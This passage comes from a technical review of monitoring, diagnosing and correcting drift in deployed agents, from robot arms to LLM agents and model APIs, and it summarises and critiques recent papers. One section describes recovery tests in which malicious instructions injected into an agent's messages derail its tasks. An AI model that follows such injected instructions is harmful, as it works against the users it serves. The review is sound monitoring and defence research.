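The reported correlations are consistent with a measure of that kind. P correlated significantly with the similarity of sentence embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning) in 29 of the 34 combinations, but with another language model's quality ratings in only 15. P could stay normal even if an agent gave wrong answers in the right vocabulary.

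Each disruption was a sudden break of about 40 words at a fixed turn, unlike gradual drift. When a conversation drifts slowly, each message is close to the one before it and becomes part of the accumulated context in S, so a monitor for slow drift needs a fixed reference, such as the original request. Hafez and colleagues computed the similarity between each reply and the first one, but they describe no test in which the topic shifts gradually.

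The student's context limit of 4,096 tokens is another possible cause of slow drift. If its replies were near their maximum of 150 tokens and the teacher's messages took about 50, the conversation would have exceeded the limit after about 20 turns. From then on, S would have included text that the student no longer received.

### Automata learned from traces

Tool calls are easier to count than words because an agent has only a limited set of them. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, used this to build finite-state machines from the logs of agents in twelve public datasets. Their method has four steps:

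1. Replace each message with an activity, such as "search" or "edit".
2. Arrange all the runs in a tree, so that runs with the same beginning share a branch.
3. Merge all the points in the tree that follow the same activity.
4. Drop any transition that occurred only once, unless it is the only way out of its state.

The result has one state per activity plus a starting state, between 7 and 43 in all. In the terms used here, S is the last activity and A the next one. The machine then gives each run an average surprise in bits per step:

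−(1/T) Σ log₂ p(next activity | current state)

A step that normally follows half the time adds 1 bit to the sum, and one that follows once in 64 times adds 6.

Cho and colleagues combined surprise with other features of each state, such as error rates and message lengths, to predict which runs would fail. On held-out runs, the AUC was 0.94 for customer-service tasks at a telecom company and 0.80 for SWE-agent, which repairs software.

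Entropy alone was much less consistent. Cho and colleagues divided each run into early, middle and late phases and computed the entropy of the activities in each:

| Dataset | Early, bits | Late, bits | AUROC for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 1.83 | 1.69 | 0.705 |
| SWE-smith | 2.17 | 1.72 | 0.656 |
| tau2-bench, telecom | 1.39 | 0.97 | 0.731 |
| tau2-bench, airline | 2.17 | 1.95 | 0.349 |
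| tau2-bench, retail | 2.32 | 2.03 | 0.436 |
| GUI-Odyssey | 1.23 | 1.19 | 0.349 |
| WebArena | 1.42 | 1.60 | 0.671 |
| AgentNet | 2.10 | 2.28 | 0.675 |

The text beside these figures gives a range of 0.611 to 0.731, which omits the three values below 0.5. In those three datasets, the signal ranked successful runs as more likely to fail. The link between looping and failure also reverses. Failed SWE-agent runs looped about twice as often as successful ones (54.8 times against 25.3), but in WebArena the successful runs looped more. An operator therefore needs labelled runs of the same kind to learn whether high or low values predict failure. Entropy also fell between the early and late phases in most datasets, so a monitor needs a separate baseline for each phase.

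Cho and colleagues also simulated a monitor that stops SWE-agent runs when they repeat themselves too much. It fired after 32% of a run on average, with a precision of 85.9% and a recall of 95.5%. These figures are high only because 84.3% of the runs failed. Flagging every run would give a higher F1 score, which combines precision and recall, than the monitor did (0.914 against 0.904), as they acknowledge. The figures also imply that the monitor would have stopped about 84% of the successful runs. A stricter threshold gave no false alarms but caught only 11.3% of the failures.

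According to the paper, 97% of SWE-agent's failures were sudden, so monitors should look for specific patterns instead of slow decline. The evidence for this is weak. The analysis looked for a gradual fall in replay fitness, the share of a run that the machine can reproduce, but replay fitness is close to 1 in nearly every run, whether it succeeds or fails, so it can't reveal a gradual decline. In the paper's other measurements, successful and failed runs start to diverge after about 9% of a run.

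A single machine perfectly reproduced the runs of four language models on the customer-service tasks. Cho and colleagues conclude that the tools and prompts shape the possible transitions more than the model does. If so, a check for impossible transitions could catch a changed tool but would probably miss a changed model, which would affect only how often each transition occurs.

### The step where a run leaves its task

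El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*, define drift onset for a single run. A task usually has many correct solutions, so they compare the run with all of them. Drift starts at step d if the run matches some correct solution before d and can't be matched to any from d onwards. Read literally, their formula also allows earlier steps, because a run that goes wrong at step 10 also has a mismatch after step 5. The intended onset is the latest step that satisfies the formula.

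Drift here has a narrower meaning than a lasting change from a reference period. An agent that has always failed 10% of its tasks would have a drift onset in each failed run, even though the agent had not changed. A rising share of runs with an onset would be drift in the wider sense. The narrower definition also requires the full set of correct solutions, which a benchmark can approximate but an operator rarely has.

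How to recover depends on what the agent did after the drift began and whether the cause is still present. If the agent only read data and the cause was a one-off slip, it is enough to delete the messages since then and restart. If the cause is still present, such as a malicious email that the agent will open again, the agent also needs a warning. If the agent sent money or deleted files, erasing messages doesn't undo those actions. El Hamraoui and colleagues send all such cases to a human.

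Their recovery method uses a small language model in five roles. It starts at a suspected onset and walks backwards through the log:

1. Decide whether the step fits the task.
2. If it doesn't, list the operations the agent carried out.
3. If any of them changed something, identify the applications involved.
4. Use their documentation to judge which changes are reversible.
5. After several suitable steps in a row, stop and choose between restoring the earlier messages and calling a human.

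The tests used 40 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday applications, with a malicious instruction inserted into the agent's messages. For injections that led only to reading, a GPT-4o agent completed 14 tasks without the injection and none with it. It completed 11 when a trained model with 2 billion parameters handled recovery, and 13 when GPT-4o did. These counts were calculated from the published percentages for each difficulty level. In the tests with a persistent cause, the GPT-4o agent completed 17 tasks without an injection, three more than in the earlier run without one, so differences of two or three tasks between recovery methods are not meaningful.

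The larger gap is detection, which the tests did not measure because an outside source always supplied the suspected onset. The results therefore show only what recovery can do after a correct alarm. They also cover only sudden, hostile interruptions, not an agent that gradually strays from its task.

### Memory and the Agent Stability Index

Drift across sessions has less direct evidence. Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposes the Agent Stability Index (ASI) for systems in which several language-model agents work together over hundreds of interactions. It combines 12 measures in four groups:

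| Group | Weight | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Similarity of answers to equivalent requests, stability of reasoning, accuracy of stated confidence |
| Tool use | 0.25 | Choice of tools, order of calls, parameter values |
| Coordination | 0.25 | Agreement between agents, messages per handoff, adherence to roles |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Length of answers, new kinds of error, rate of human intervention |

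Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfectly stable. The index averages the measures in each group over the latest 50 interactions, then takes a weighted sum of those averages. It raises an alarm when the total stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row. The first 20 interactions serve as the baseline.

All of Rath's results, including the claimed benefits of countermeasures, come from a simulation of 847 workflows representing between 3 and 18 months of use. In the simulation, the index fell below 0.85 after a median of 73 interactions, and task success was 87.3% in stable systems and 50.6% in drifted ones. Simulated workflows with explicit long-term memory kept 21% more of their stability. These figures follow from the simulator's assumptions, so even with small p-values they are not estimates of how often real agents drift.

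The index lists quantities that an operator could measure in a real log, but averaging them hides severe problems. The rate of human intervention makes up a third of a group weighted 0.20. If humans had to intervene in every interaction, the index would fall by at most 0.07, from a typical starting value of 0.94 to 0.87, which would not trigger an alarm. Separate limits for each measure, calibrated together to control false alarms, would avoid this. Another problem is that Rath measures adherence to roles as the mutual information between agents and task types, which would not change if two agents swapped roles completely.

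The robot experiment described earlier provides evidence that memory can cause drift, because only the memory changed. An operator can test a language-model agent for this by running identical tasks with an empty memory, an early copy and the current one. If the success rate is lower only with the current memory, the notes stored in it are the cause.

### Limiting risk when retrieval and tools drift

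Instead of locating drift, an operator can limit the harm it does by having the agent stop or ask for help more often. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, do this with conformal risk control, a method that uses past cases to set a limit on future losses. Each step of a run gets a risk score S_j between 0 and 1, for example from a check of whether a retrieved document supports the question. The score for the run is

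1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂) … (1 − S_T)

Three steps with scores of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 give 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80, or about 0.32. The system accepts a run if its score is at most λ, and otherwise intervenes by retrieving again, using a safer tool, declining to answer or calling a human. To set λ, it takes n past runs with known outcomes and chooses the largest value for which

(1 + number of accepted failures) / (n + 1) ≤ α

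With 99 past runs and a target risk α of 0.08, the system may accept at most seven past runs that failed. If future runs are like the past ones, the expected share of all runs that are accepted but fail is at most 8%.

When retrieval or tools drift, future runs are no longer like the past ones. ToolChain-CRC gives more weight to past runs that resemble the current ones, and lowers its target when few of them do. Opoku and Banahene compared it with two simpler policies in a simulation where retrieval became less reliable, tool outputs noisier and tasks harder:

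| Policy | Risk after drift | Risk after drift, mean of 20 seeds | Share of runs with an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only the final answer | 0.104 | 0.110 | 56.8% |
| Score the whole run, fixed limit | 0.013 | 0.024 | 64.3% |
| ToolChain-CRC | 0.006 | 0.019 | 67.7% |

Most of the improvement comes from scoring the whole run. A fluent final answer can rest on the wrong document, which a score based on the answer alone doesn't reflect. Adjusting for drift adds much less. In a test with real questions from the SQuAD reading dataset, the fixed limit and ToolChain-CRC had the same risk after drift, 0.010, but ToolChain-CRC intervened in 58.1% of runs, compared with 55.0% for the fixed limit.

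The risk figures count failures as a share of all runs, including those the system stopped. If the intervention rates were the same after drift as overall, about 24% of the runs accepted on the final answer alone would have failed, compared with about 4% under the fixed limit and 2% with ToolChain-CRC. However, two runs in three need another attempt or a human, which few operators would accept as normal service. A high intervention rate is also a sign that something has changed and needs repair.

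The theoretical guarantee also weakens under drift. It adds a margin that depends on how far current runs are from past ones and how many similar past runs exist. In the paper's audit, the median margin after drift was 0.675, more than eight times the target of 0.08. The observed risk was only 0.003, so the method worked well in that simulation, but the guarantee was too loose to be useful.

### Changes on the provider's side

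Providers often offer endpoints pinned to a named version, and *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) notes that developers rely on them to avoid unexpected failures. But a provider may still change the hardware, the serving software or the model itself. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, point out that a bank could fully validate an agent one day and find it running on different weights the next. They recommend checking the provider's version number automatically, but this catches only changes the provider labels.

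*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites a case that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. Faults in the company's serving infrastructure degraded Claude's answers and went undetected for weeks, although they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. Agents are especially exposed to such faults because they can make many requests in one task. If each request had an independent 16% chance of being affected, a task with 20 requests would have a 97% chance of being affected at least once.

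Some tests for such changes use log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens. *Log Probability Tracking* reports that these can reveal a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, but only some providers return log probabilities.

B3IT, a method from Chauvin and colleagues, needs only the model's output. It uses border inputs, which are prompts for which the model's two most likely tokens are almost exactly tied. The probability of a token is proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the model's score for it and T is the temperature. Suppose two tokens are tied, and an update raises one token's score by 0.02. At T = 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.5%, and a standard test would need nearly 80,000 queries to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. At T = 0.01, the probability rises to 88%, and about 11 queries are enough. Without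 a near tie, a low temperature hides the change, because the model picks the leading token almost every time both before and after the update.

B3IT works as follows:

1. Send many random short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature.
2. Keep the prompts that give more than one answer.
3. Sample these repeatedly to record their normal answers.
4. Sample them again later and test whether the answers have changed.

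Chauvin and colleagues tried this on 131 endpoints from 34 providers. For most endpoints, they needed fewer than 1,500 requests to find border inputs. On a benchmark of small model changes, B3IT performed about as well as methods that use log probabilities. It cost a thirtieth as much as the next best method that uses only outputs.

A fault that affects only some requests is harder to detect. If 16% of requests go to a faulty server that always gives one of two tied answers, that answer's share rises only from 50% to 58%. Detecting this would take about 300 queries instead of 11. The test can also be too sensitive, since a new graphics processor or compiler can change the answers without making the agent worse.

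### Separating provider changes from tools and users

The operator can keep a fixed set of test tasks to find out whether a change matters and whether the provider caused it. The set includes a replay test, which gives the model stored contexts that each end just before an action. The operator usually can't read the model's action probabilities, so the test has to sample each action repeatedly with the same settings. The operator saves each step separately because once the model chooses a different tool call, the stored result no longer matches it.

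The operator also runs a set of complete tasks with the live tools, starting from the same accounts and an empty memory. Suppose the agent books travel. The two tests and the live success rate then point to different causes:

| Actions on stored contexts | Success on fixed tasks with live tools | Success with real users | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Lower | Lower | The served model changed for the worse |
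| Unchanged | Lower | Lower | A tool changed, for example a flight search that now leaves out taxes |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Lower | Users want something different, such as trips with more stops, or the agent's memory has degraded |
| Changed | Unchanged | Unchanged | The served model changed harmlessly |

Running the fixed tasks with the current memory distinguishes between the two causes in the third row. The pattern in the first row can also hide a tool fault that began at the same time. If the provider still serves an older version, running the live tasks on it would show whether the success rate recovers.

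As with the swap tests, the number of runs matters. With 200 tasks in each round, a fall from 90% to 80% is about 2.8 times its standard error. The alarm limit must also come from samples of the same size as the later checks. If an operator sets the limit from averages of 250 samples and then checks averages of 25, the averages vary about three times as much as the limit allows for. Narayanan and Nagaraj simulated a check that compares agents' written reasoning with a validated baseline. A common calibration method, which splits the baseline in half, flagged about 90% of the highest-risk agents even though nothing had changed. Calibrating by simulating the check exactly as it would run in production removed these false alarms.

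Fixed tasks can still miss a fault that affects only some kinds of request. If a provider sends long contexts to a faulty server, tests that use only short contexts will give normal results while real sessions fail. The stored contexts should therefore cover the same lengths, languages and tools as the agent's actual work.

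## Recalibrating an agent after an alarm

Once the operator knows what changed, they have to decide how much of the system to change in response. Worn pads and bad software updates call for a repair, not for learning. For other causes there are six corrections, listed here from the smallest change to the largest:

| Correction | Diagnosis that calls for it | Data it needs | How it can do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
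| Reset the monitor's baseline | Conditions changed, but the agent works as well as before | Recent episodes with checked outcomes | The monitor accepts a fault as normal |
| Correct a sensor or actuator offset | Readings or movements are wrong by a steady amount | A reference measurement, or commanded and actual movements | A wrong estimate makes a healthy robot miss |
| Update the failure predictor | Its scores no longer separate failing episodes from successful ones | The outcome of each episode | Wrong outcomes make its ranking worse |
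| Adapt a few parameters or a context estimate | The change is of a kind that training covered, such as a weaker joint | A short stretch of recent observations and actions | The policy hides wear until it can no longer compensate |
| Fine-tune the policy | The policy observes the new conditions correctly but responds badly | New episodes or demonstrations, mixed with old ones | The policy loses earlier abilities |
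| Retrain the policy | Fine-tuning fails, or many things changed at once | Data or a simulator covering old and new conditions | New behaviour that nobody has tested |

Small corrections are quicker to test and easier to undo, so the operator should start with the smallest one that fits the diagnosis.

A context estimate is an extra input that describes current conditions, such as how well the pads grip. The policy learns during training how to act on each value, so only the estimate has to change in deployment. The joint-health method described earlier works this way. The policy may respond badly to conditions outside its training range, such as a joint at 30% strength when it trained only with joints at 60% or more.

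Fine-tuning continues training from the current weights, so the data should include old episodes to limit forgetting. After fine-tuning, a later repair can cause new drift. For example, a policy that has learned to squeeze harder with worn pads may crush parts when a technician fits new ones. Full retraining takes the most data and testing, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how much harm failures do in the meantime.

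### How a fault can disappear into the baseline

Resetting the baseline doesn't change how the agent acts, which makes it the quickest correction and the easiest to misuse. A new baseline is the right response when the parts on a sorting line start to come in two colours and bipredictability falls by a quarter, but the arm sorts as well as before. If the gripper pads had worn down instead, the same reset would silence the alarm and leave the fault in place.

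Checking outcomes first may not prevent this. With five tries per part, the arm with worn pads still succeeds in 96.9% of its episodes, and a test of 50 episodes would show no failures about a fifth of the time. If the operator accepts this state as normal and the chance that a single try succeeds then falls from 50% to 30%, the arm's success rate falls to 83%, but the monitor measures only the wear since the operator accepted the worn state.

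A baseline that updates itself can absorb a fault even if no one resets it. Suppose a monitor compares each reading with the average of the latest 1,000, and wear raises the readings by 0.001 standard deviations each time. That average lags by about 500 readings, so new readings are on average only half a standard deviation above it, however long the wear continues. After 10,000 readings, the series has risen by 10 standard deviations. With a fixed baseline, the expected reading would have crossed a three-standard-deviation limit after 3,000 readings.

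A series of small resets, each reasonable by itself, can add up to a large fault. The remedy is to keep the first baseline as well as the current one and compare new readings with both. The current baseline shows what has changed since the last correction, and the first shows how far the agent has moved in total. The operator can then limit that total, for example by having a technician inspect the arm once the total passes two standard deviations.

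### Correcting an offset without retraining

If every command moves a robot's hand 1 centimetre too far to the left, the controller can subtract 1 centimetre. The hard part is estimating the offset while the robot works. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *RoboThink*, gave this job to a vision-language model, by default Claude Opus 5.5. Their system works as follows:

1. The policy plans a chunk of actions and executes the first ten.
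2. After the first three chunks, and then after every fourth, the model receives recent camera images and a table of commanded and actual hand movements.
3. The model reports the direction and rough size of any offset on each axis.
4. A template turns the report into feedback text, such as an instruction to push slightly to the right.
5. The policy reads this text alongside its task and adjusts its actions until the next report.

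No weights change during deployment, but the policy must first learn to interpret the feedback. Zhang and colleagues trained the policy's action module on 840 simulated episodes, using the vision-language model's own estimates to produce the corrected actions. They also paired the same situation with different feedback and different corrections, so the policy had to use the feedback to succeed.

They tested it on nine tasks from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, that they had left out of the feedback training. A constant offset added 0.1 to every dimension of the action, and a random one drew a value between −0.1 and 0.1 for each dimension in each episode. The table gives the share of successful episodes:

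| Method | Constant offset | Random offset | No offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.96 |
| Untrained policy with the feedback in its prompt | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Untrained policy, estimate subtracted from its actions | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| RoboThink | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.89 |

Plain subtraction did about as well as the trained feedback channel, but it requires the engineer to know the command format and to know that the fault is an offset. The people who maintain a robot usually know the format, and a diagnosis may identify the type of fault. Training the policy to read feedback therefore adds little for a simple offset.

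In episodes without an offset, RoboThink lowered the success rate by 0.07, from 0.96 to 0.89, a difference of three episodes in 45, because the model sometimes detected an offset that wasn't there. Two further training runs gave success rates of 0.93 and 0.84, so the size of the drop is uncertain. If it is 0.07, leaving the correction on all the time raises overall success only when more than about one episode in seven has a random offset.

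Starting the correction only after a failure avoids most of this loss. In a variant of the experiment, the policy acted alone on the first try and with the model's help only on a second. Success without an offset was 0.97, the same as for two tries without the model, while success under a constant offset rose from 0.07 to 0.84. On RoboTwin, a simulator of two-armed robots, the original weights controlled the robot whenever no feedback was active. Across all 50 tasks in ordinary scenes, success rose from 0.12 to 0.74 with a constant offset and from 0.31 to 0.56 with a random one, and stayed at 0.91 without an offset.

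The system can't supply a skill that the policy lacks. When tests combined a random offset with an object moving, the camera shifting or an obstacle appearing during the episode, success rose only from 0.04 to 0.20. Offsets that change are also harder. When the offset reversed partway through, success was 0.51, and it rose to 0.71 after Zhang and colleagues added a sentence to the model's prompt saying that the offset might change. With a downward pull on held objects, which the training had not included, the system raised success from 0.41 to 0.59.

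An encoder with a wrong zero point would probably be harder still. Zhang and colleagues compare the RoboTwin offsets to this fault, but in their simulator the offset shows up in the measured joint angles. On a real arm with this fault, the joint readings look normal, so the model would have to detect it from the camera images.

All the tests ran in simulation, and the robot stood still for about 8 seconds during each call to the model. Successful LIBERO episodes took a median of 55 seconds, compared with 11 for the policy alone.

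RoboThink can also correct the task instead of the movement. When the robot had received the wrong task and only the vision-language model had the right one, the model rewrote the instruction, and the robot retraced its movements and started again. The robot completed the right task in 96% of episodes with the model and in none without it. This method needs no training, but it assumes that the robot can undo its actions.

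### A failure monitor that keeps learning

A failure predictor can go out of date even when the policy is fixed, because it learned what failure looks like under the old conditions. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, built one that learns from the outcome of every episode after deployment. It reads the internal activations of a vision-language-action model and gives each moment a risk score. Most of the monitor is a network that stays fixed after its initial training. Only the last layer changes, a list θ of 130 weights. After each episode, the monitor chooses the θ that minimizes

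Σ ρ^(e−k) · (mean squared error on episode k) + a‖θ − θ₀‖²

plus a very small penalty on large weights. The sum runs over all episodes k up to the latest one, e. The error is the difference between the score and the outcome, which is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The discount ρ is 0.999, so an episode from 60 episodes ago still has 94% of its original weight.

The second term keeps θ close to the original weights θ₀ while there are few outcomes. If the score were a single number for all episodes, a = 10 would act like ten extra episodes at the original score. With an original score of 0.2 and six failures in the first ten episodes, the new score would be (6 + 10 × 0.2)/20 = 0.4.

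The alarm threshold moves separately, and only after successful episodes. It rises by 0.045 if the monitor raised a false alarm and falls by 0.005 if it didn't, so it settles where one success in ten triggers a false alarm. When Jadhav and colleagues moved the threshold after every episode, the monitor flagged only 29% of failing episodes, compared with 94% under the original rule. The altered rule also absorbs faults, because it keeps alarms at 10% of all episodes. The published rates imply that about a third of the episodes failed, so it could flag at most about 30% of the failures.

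The simulated tests used LIBERO tasks. After 200 normal episodes for training and calibration, the conditions changed without notice every 60 episodes. The changes were altered lighting, recoloured objects, both together, a moved camera, and wear (slippery fingers or weaker movements). Another change, to the colour of the walls, was harmless. One set of tasks, LIBERO-Plus, had its own seven kinds of change, including sensor noise and reworded instructions.

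The next table compares the learning monitor with a copy whose weights stayed frozen. Here the AUC compares each episode's highest score between failing and successful episodes of the same task. The last two columns give the learning monitor's AUC minus the frozen monitor's, before conditions changed and after they returned to normal.

| Set of tasks | Frozen, under drift | Learning, under drift | Difference before any change | Difference after return to normal |
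|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, long tasks | 0.707 | 0.736 | −0.038 | +0.024 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 0.698 | 0.748 | −0.019 | +0.094 |
| LIBERO-Plus | 0.781 | 0.802 | −0.014 | −0.002 |
| LIBERO-Spatial, new random seeds | 0.719 | 0.752 | 0.000 | +0.002 |
| LIBERO-Spatial, different policy | 0.663 | 0.656 | −0.034 | 0.000 |

The gains under drift were small, between 0.02 and 0.05 on four of the five sets. For wear alone, the learning monitor was better on two of the four sets that included it and slightly worse on the other two. A simpler monitor that scores how unusual the activations are, without using outcomes, was better on LIBERO-Goal (0.805) and worse on LIBERO-10 (0.663).

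The monitor lost almost no performance when conditions returned to normal, probably because it discounted earlier outcomes slowly and so kept using them. This is reassuring, because a monitor that had adapted to dim light might have failed when the lights came back on. However, the figures have no confidence intervals, and each sequence of conditions included only one return. Learning hurt performance more at the start, when the frozen monitor already fitted the conditions and the few new outcomes mostly added noise.

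Monitors did worse when they discarded old knowledge. A monitor retrained on recent episodes whenever a drift test fired had a lower AUC than the frozen one on every set. Resetting the last layer to its original weights at the exact moment of each change also lowered the AUC, by 0.02 to 0.09.

Jadhav and colleagues also replayed 434 recorded runs of four vision-language-action models on real robot arms. After an unannounced switch to a new task or policy version, the average AUC was 0.656 for the learning monitor, 0.613 for a monitor refitted from scratch at the switch, and 0.536 for the frozen one. The learning and frozen monitors both scored 0.53 in the first ten runs after the switch, but in runs 21 to 30 the learning monitor scored 0.71 and the frozen one 0.51. A task switch is a much larger change than wear, and an operator usually knows about it.

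False alarms stayed at 8% to 9% of successful episodes overall, but rose to between 19% and 37% when the lighting and the objects changed together. Outcome labels also have to be correct, since reversing a fifth of them lowered the AUC on every set of tasks. If an alarm stops the robot, the operator never learns whether that episode would have failed. Even with perfect labels, a better failure monitor doesn't make the policy succeed more often, so the operator still has to correct the policy or the robot.

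### Loops that join detection to correction

Some designs start the correction automatically. Ameur, Brik and Ksentini, in *Uncertainty-Aware Zero-Touch Drift Management for Trustworthy DRL in 5G/6G Networks*, propose one for agents that divide radio capacity among different kinds of mobile traffic. "Zero-touch" means that no person takes part. Their alarm uses a Composite Drift Index:

D = (D_KPI + D_SA + I · D_U) / 3

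D_KPI measures how far network performance figures, such as delay, are from their reference values. D_SA is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence between current and reference state-action pairs. D_U is the change in the agent's epistemic uncertainty, which is how unsure the agent is because an input is unlike its training data. The switch I is 1 at regular intervals and whenever D_KPI or D_SA exceeds its own limit. Otherwise it is 0, which saves computation. The switch also makes the index jump when nothing has changed. If all three parts stay at 0.3, the index is 0.2 at most steps and 0.3 at the regular checks, so the alarm limit has to allow for both.

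After an alarm, a simple rule-based policy takes over until the agent has retrained on a mixture of old and recent data. Ameur and colleagues tested the detection on sudden, lasting drift in a simulated network. The index classified 90.6% of cases correctly, compared with 81.2% for the best of three other detectors. They claim an improvement of up to 23.4%, but the gaps in their published scores are 9 to 21 percentage points. They did not test whether the fallback policy keeps the service running or whether retraining restores it.

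Their loop is also vulnerable to the absorption problem. It updates its reference data whenever there is no alarm and computes two of its limits from recent values, so a slow enough decline could shift both the reference data and those limits.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TwinLoop*, tested the other half of such a loop. In their simulation, 45 to 65 vehicles each decide whether to process a computing task on board or send it to one of 16 roadside servers. Each vehicle has its own agent, which keeps learning. The correction has three stages:

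1. Copy the current state of the system, including server speeds, queues and the weights of every agent, into a simulator.
2. Train the agents there for 500 simulated seconds, which takes about 20 seconds of real time.
3. Send the new weights back to the vehicles, where ordinary learning continues.

The average time to complete a task, in seconds, was:

| Conditions | Frozen agents | Learning without the simulator | One simulator run per phase | Two runs | Four runs |
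|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More vehicles and heavier tasks | 27.0 | 18.3 | 10.2 | 8.3 | 9.7 |
| Half the servers slowed, more tasks | 37.0 | 11.9 | 10.5 | 10.7 | 12.2 |
| Servers restored, lighter tasks | 5.7 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.7 |

Relearning in the simulator helped most after the first change, when it cut the average time by 44%. By the third phase it no longer helped. In every phase, four runs gave worse results than two, so more corrections are not always better, even when each one starts from an accurate copy of the system.

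That accuracy is the main reason for caution. The "physical" system was also a simulation, built with the same software as its copy, and the copy received the new server speeds and task rates exactly. A simulator of a gripping arm would have to include the current wear of the pads, which the operator may not know. If the simulator still assumed new pads, the agent would practise for conditions that no longer exist. The simulator runs also started at preset times in each phase. Zhang, Wang and colleagues leave detecting the change to future work, so TwinLoop doesn't show how the correction would perform after late or false alarms.

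The HalfCheetah monitor of Hafez and colleagues is part of a larger design, the Information Digital Twin, which also includes a stage for correcting the agent. Without changing the policy's weights, this stage would filter the agent's observations when the deviation comes mostly from forward uncertainty, and damp its actions when it comes mostly from backward uncertainty. In their 2026 paper, Hafez and colleagues specify where these adjustments would act but not how to calculate them, and they state that they did not test this stage. No later test seems to have appeared.

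The proposed rule may not identify the right adjustment, because it compares forward and backward uncertainty, which often rise together. The wrong adjustment could make the problem worse. For example, if a weak joint executes only 60% of each command and the controller then reduces commands by a fifth, the joint delivers 48% of the original command.

### Accepting a correction

A correction that works in a paper can still make a particular robot worse, so the operator needs a way to decide whether to keep it. The following procedure is a proposal, not a published standard:

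1. Save the present version of everything that affects behaviour: weights, software, settings, memory, alarm limits and baseline.
2. Set aside test cases from both the old and the new conditions, and keep them out of the data used for the correction.
3. Write down the pass marks before running any test.
4. Run the old and the corrected agent on both sets of cases.
5. Run the corrected agent beside the old one, first without control of the robot and then on a random share of the work.
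6. Keep the saved version ready, with a rule for returning to it.
7. Record a new baseline only after the corrected agent has passed.

Old conditions belong in the test even if they seem to have gone, because they can return, for example when winter comes back or a technician replaces the pads. If the operator can't recreate them on the robot, they can test on a simulator or a freshly serviced robot instead.

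The pass marks determine how many test runs the operator needs. Suppose the old agent succeeds in 80% of episodes under the new conditions and the operator expects the corrected one to succeed in 90%. Each agent then needs about 200 episodes for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. Under the old conditions, the operator checks whether the correction has done harm. If both agents succeed in 95% of episodes, ruling out a loss of more than 5 percentage points requires about 235 episodes each. Ruling out a loss of more than 2 points requires nearly 1,500 each, which may be practical only in a simulator.

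In the first part of the side-by-side trial, the corrected agent receives the live inputs and the operator compares its proposed actions with those of the old agent. This can reveal a dangerous command before the robot carries it out. The comparison can't measure success, because the corrected agent's actions would have led to different observations had the robot carried them out. In the second part, the two agents take turns on the same robot. Their order is random because if the old agent always worked in the morning and the corrected one in the afternoon, a workshop that warms up during the day could make the correction look better or worse than it is.

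The operator can use a CUSUM on failures to decide when to return to the old agent. The delay formula gives a delay of about 160 episodes for a CUSUM designed to detect a rise in the failure rate from 10% to 20%, if the operator accepts one unnecessary return per 1,000 episodes. An unnecessary return does little harm if the old agent is still usable, so the operator can choose a more sensitive limit than for an alarm that stops production.

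Returning to the old agent may no longer be safe, since its failures led to the correction. The operator may then need a slower, simpler policy to fall back on, and should test that policy and the switch to it before the trial begins. Returning to the old agent also restores only the software, so it won't repair a crushed part or recover money that a language-model agent has already sent.

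## Retraining early compared with waiting for performance to fall

Retraining an agent too early spends money on computing and testing and may replace a policy that still works, while waiting too long allows more failures. The best time to retrain depends on how fast failures accumulate, what retraining costs, and how often the signal that triggers it is wrong.

Researchers usually speak of "retraining policies", but "rule" avoids confusion with the agent's own policy. Four rules are common:

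| Rule | The operator retrains when | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | A set number of episodes has passed | A rough idea of how fast performance declines | Retrains in quiet periods and reacts late to a sudden change |
| Forecast | Predicted losses exceed the cost of retraining | A history with a trend in it | Can't foresee abrupt changes |
| Drift alarm | A monitor of observations, actions and outcomes raises an alarm | A baseline from normal operation | Retrains after harmless changes |
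| Performance threshold | Measured performance falls past a set level | Rewards or checked outcomes | Failures accumulate first |

The first three rules retrain early, and the last is reactive. A detector such as ADWIN belongs with the last rule when it runs on a model's errors, because it can respond only after the errors increase. Several studies call such a detector "drift-triggered", but their results provide little evidence about alarms from information measures.

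### Steady decline

Take the loss from one failed episode as the unit of cost. Suppose that the average loss, beyond that of a freshly trained policy, grows by g per episode. After T episodes the accumulated loss is gT²/2. If retraining costs R and happens every T episodes, the average cost per episode is

gT/2 + R/T

The first term grows with T and the second shrinks. The sum is smallest where its derivative, g/2 − R/T², is zero, so the best interval is

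T = √(2R/g)

For example, suppose R = 50 and the failure rate rises by 1 percentage point every 100 episodes, so g = 0.0001. The best retraining interval is then 1,000 episodes, and the average cost is 0.1 per episode, half from failures and half from retraining.

The operator doesn't need precise estimates. An interval twice or half as long as the best one raises the average cost by only 25%. Because the interval depends on the square root of R, an estimate of R has to be wrong by a factor of four to double or halve the interval.

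At the best moment to retrain, the failure rate is 10 percentage points above normal. A performance threshold set at that level would trigger retraining at the same time as the schedule, if the operator could measure the failure rate without delay. Under steady decline, waiting raises the average cost only when the threshold is too high or the measurement too slow. With a threshold of 30 percentage points, the interval between retrainings becomes 3,000 episodes and the average cost rises to 0.167.

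The time retraining takes also adds to the average cost. If training and testing take L episodes, the new policy fits conditions that are already L episodes old, which adds gL whatever the retraining interval. In the example, a delay of 500 episodes adds 0.05. Retraining more often can't remove this increase, but training for predicted conditions might.

### A sudden change

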